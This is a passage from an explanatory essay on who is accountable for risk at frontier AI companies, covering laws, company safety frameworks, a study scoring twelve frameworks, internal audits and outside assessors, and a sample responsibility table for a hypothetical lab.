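| UK Senior Managers Regime | A senior manager for each required responsibility | Taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area |
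| FAA safety management rules | One accountable executive | The safety of the whole operation |
| EU Code of Practice | Executives who own the risk, another who monitors it, and people for oversight and assurance | Their own share of managing systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing, unless the company's own framework names someone |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Three contacts | Inquiries from officials |

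### What AI companies promise in writing

A company's own framework may require an owner where the law doesn't. In its framework of 30 June, xAI (2026) says that it designates "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing the risks it has identified and for watching for critical incidents. The passage doesn't name them or match them to particular risks. xAI also says that "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if letting it run would increase a risk too much, but the passage doesn't specify who "we" includes, so an engineer who reads it during an incident can't tell whether she may shut the system down herself.

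Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its scaling policy and kept the post in later versions up to 2.2, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The officer approved decisions to train or release models and made sure the work had enough resources. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has one section on governance and another on outside review of the company's risk reports.

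OpenAI relies more on a committee. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and advises the company's leaders. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets California's law and the EU Code. Under the framework, the company won't release a model whose remaining risk is too high, and it records why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what could change that judgement. This record helps accountability because an investigator can compare it with what happened. But the advisory group only advises, so its members don't answer for a release the way the leaders who approve it do.

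The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council would approve plans for dealing with a dangerous capability. Under that wording, each council could think that another was handling the plan. Councils bring more expertise to a decision than one person can, but people still need to know which council decides and who is accountable if it decides badly.

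### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the written frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 25 for partial treatment, 50 for moderate treatment, 75 for substantial detail and 100 for exemplary treatment. Scores of 10 and 90 were also possible. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. They then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by importance.

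The median score was 20 per cent on risk governance, which covers who decides, who advises and who checks. Cohere scored lowest, at 7 per cent, and Anthropic highest, at 49. No company had a central function that coordinated all its AI risk management. Eight of the 12 scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic got 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere got 25 each for roles that came close.

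Ten companies scored at least 50 per cent on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but only three scored that high on naming risk owners, with Microsoft first at 75 per cent. A company can therefore have a rule for the decision without having named anyone responsible for the risk.

Anthropic lost marks because Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether its officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them. Naming one person for everything solves the problem critics raised, but an officer who approves a release and also monitors whether the company follows its policy is partly checking their own work.

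A company could have scored 75 per cent on governance by copying its rivals' best practice on every criterion. None of those practices requires a scientific discovery, so the newness of the field is a weak excuse for the low scores.

The scores have serious limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company's score can be higher or lower than its practices deserve, depending on how thorough its document is. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had promised. The criteria also reward a company for having a process, even a poor one. Scoring involves judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came second on governance with 38 per cent.

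The results are also becoming dated. They cover Anthropic's policy before its February rewrite, and OpenAI's May 2026 framework, which has a chapter on allocating responsibility, came out too late to be included. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader and more recent comparison, again ranked Anthropic first, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. The index covers much more than named owners, so it can't show whether naming them made the difference.

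### Auditors inside and assessors from outside

A company can name an owner for every duty and still not know whether the owners do what the framework says. Banks and other companies use internal auditors to check. Because the auditors report to the board, the managers whose work they examine can't easily suppress the findings. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts, slow down releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. Governance audits examine who has the authority to decide, how staff escalate problems and who can override a safety decision. They are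 cheaper, and their results stay valid longer because these arrangements change less often.

Diffusion of responsibility is mostly a governance problem, so a cheaper, non-technical audit suits it. An auditor at Dana's lab could pick twenty closed cases and ask who owned each one, when that person learned of it and what evidence they saw before closing it. Judging whether Ravi's colleague read the transcripts correctly would require a specialist who understands how the model works.

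Gomez and colleagues favour combining in-house and outside auditing, led by a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outsiders. An in-house team can see secrets with less risk of a leak, but people may doubt its independence. An outside firm has the opposite problem. Choosing how often to audit is also difficult. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company that audits once a year would release about three between audits. Auditing every release in depth would slow development, and safety staff would spend much of their time answering auditors' questions.

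No frontier lab has published results from an audit of this kind, and the paper is a proposal supported by the experience of other industries. The nearest thing in practice is the outside assessors that two companies brought in during late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced four outside organisations that also publish independently, though it can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

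These terms improve on the 12 frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied, none of which promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. But an assessor can examine only what someone thinks to look at. Assessors would be most useful if they could ask for the list of owners and then check whether the people on it acted like owners.

### A table for one release

The list for a single release at Dana's lab might look like the table below. A real lab would name a person and a deputy instead of the jobs shown here.

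| Duty | Who does it | Who answers | Who may stop | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological testing | The biology test team | The biology lead | The biology lead | Outside biologists, who write some of the tests |
| Cyber testing | The cyber test team, and anyone who finds an odd result | Ravi | Ravi, or any employee for one day | A reviewer who rereads some of the transcripts |
| Monitoring after launch | Monitoring staff, in shifts | The head of monitoring | The person on shift, by switching off a feature | Internal auditors, who plant fake misuse |
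| Incident response | The engineers on call | The head of security | The engineer on call | An outside assessor, who reads the incident reports |
| Stop decision | Risk staff, who combine the leads' estimates | The head of product | The head of product or the head of safety | The board's safety committee |

Any number of people can do the work, and several can have the power to stop it, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than failing to pause when necessary. The "Who answers" column must hold exactly one name, and that person decides when work resumes after someone else pauses it. The checker must not do the work, answer for it, or report to anyone who does either.

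In the last row, the head of safety can stop a release that the head of product wants. If they can't agree, the chief executive decides, signs a written explanation and is accountable for the result. Without that rule, each head could say that the other had made the decision.

If someone had filled in the row for cyber testing when Dana posted her message, it would have listed sixty people under "Who does it", the policy director under "Who answers", the head of product under "Who may stop" and nobody under "Who checks". A reader could have seen the problem in a minute, months before the launch, without knowing any psychology.

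A double entry does more damage than a blank because the cell looks full, whereas a blank is easy to find. If "monitoring and security" are jointly responsible for misuse after launch, the monitoring staff may pass on an alert and consider it dealt with, while the security staff wait for someone to tell them it is serious. "The safety committee" is also a multiple entry, since it stands for every member. A name that appears in every row is a different warning sign, because one person can't examine five things closely in the same week.

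People may also fill in the table to please an auditor and then ignore it. The lab can test for this by asking staff separately who is responsible for dealing with a particular problem, such as a weakness that appears only in long files. If Ravi and the coding group each name the other, the duty has no owner, even if the table lists one. If both claim it, they need to agree before the next odd result arrives on which of them will act.

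A table can't show that a duty lacks an owner if nobody thought to give that duty a row. New features tend to bring hazards, so an engineer who adds a feature should have to say which row covers it, and ask for a new row if none does. Under that rule, Dana's group would have had to raise long files with Ravi when it extended the model, well before she had any odd results to post.
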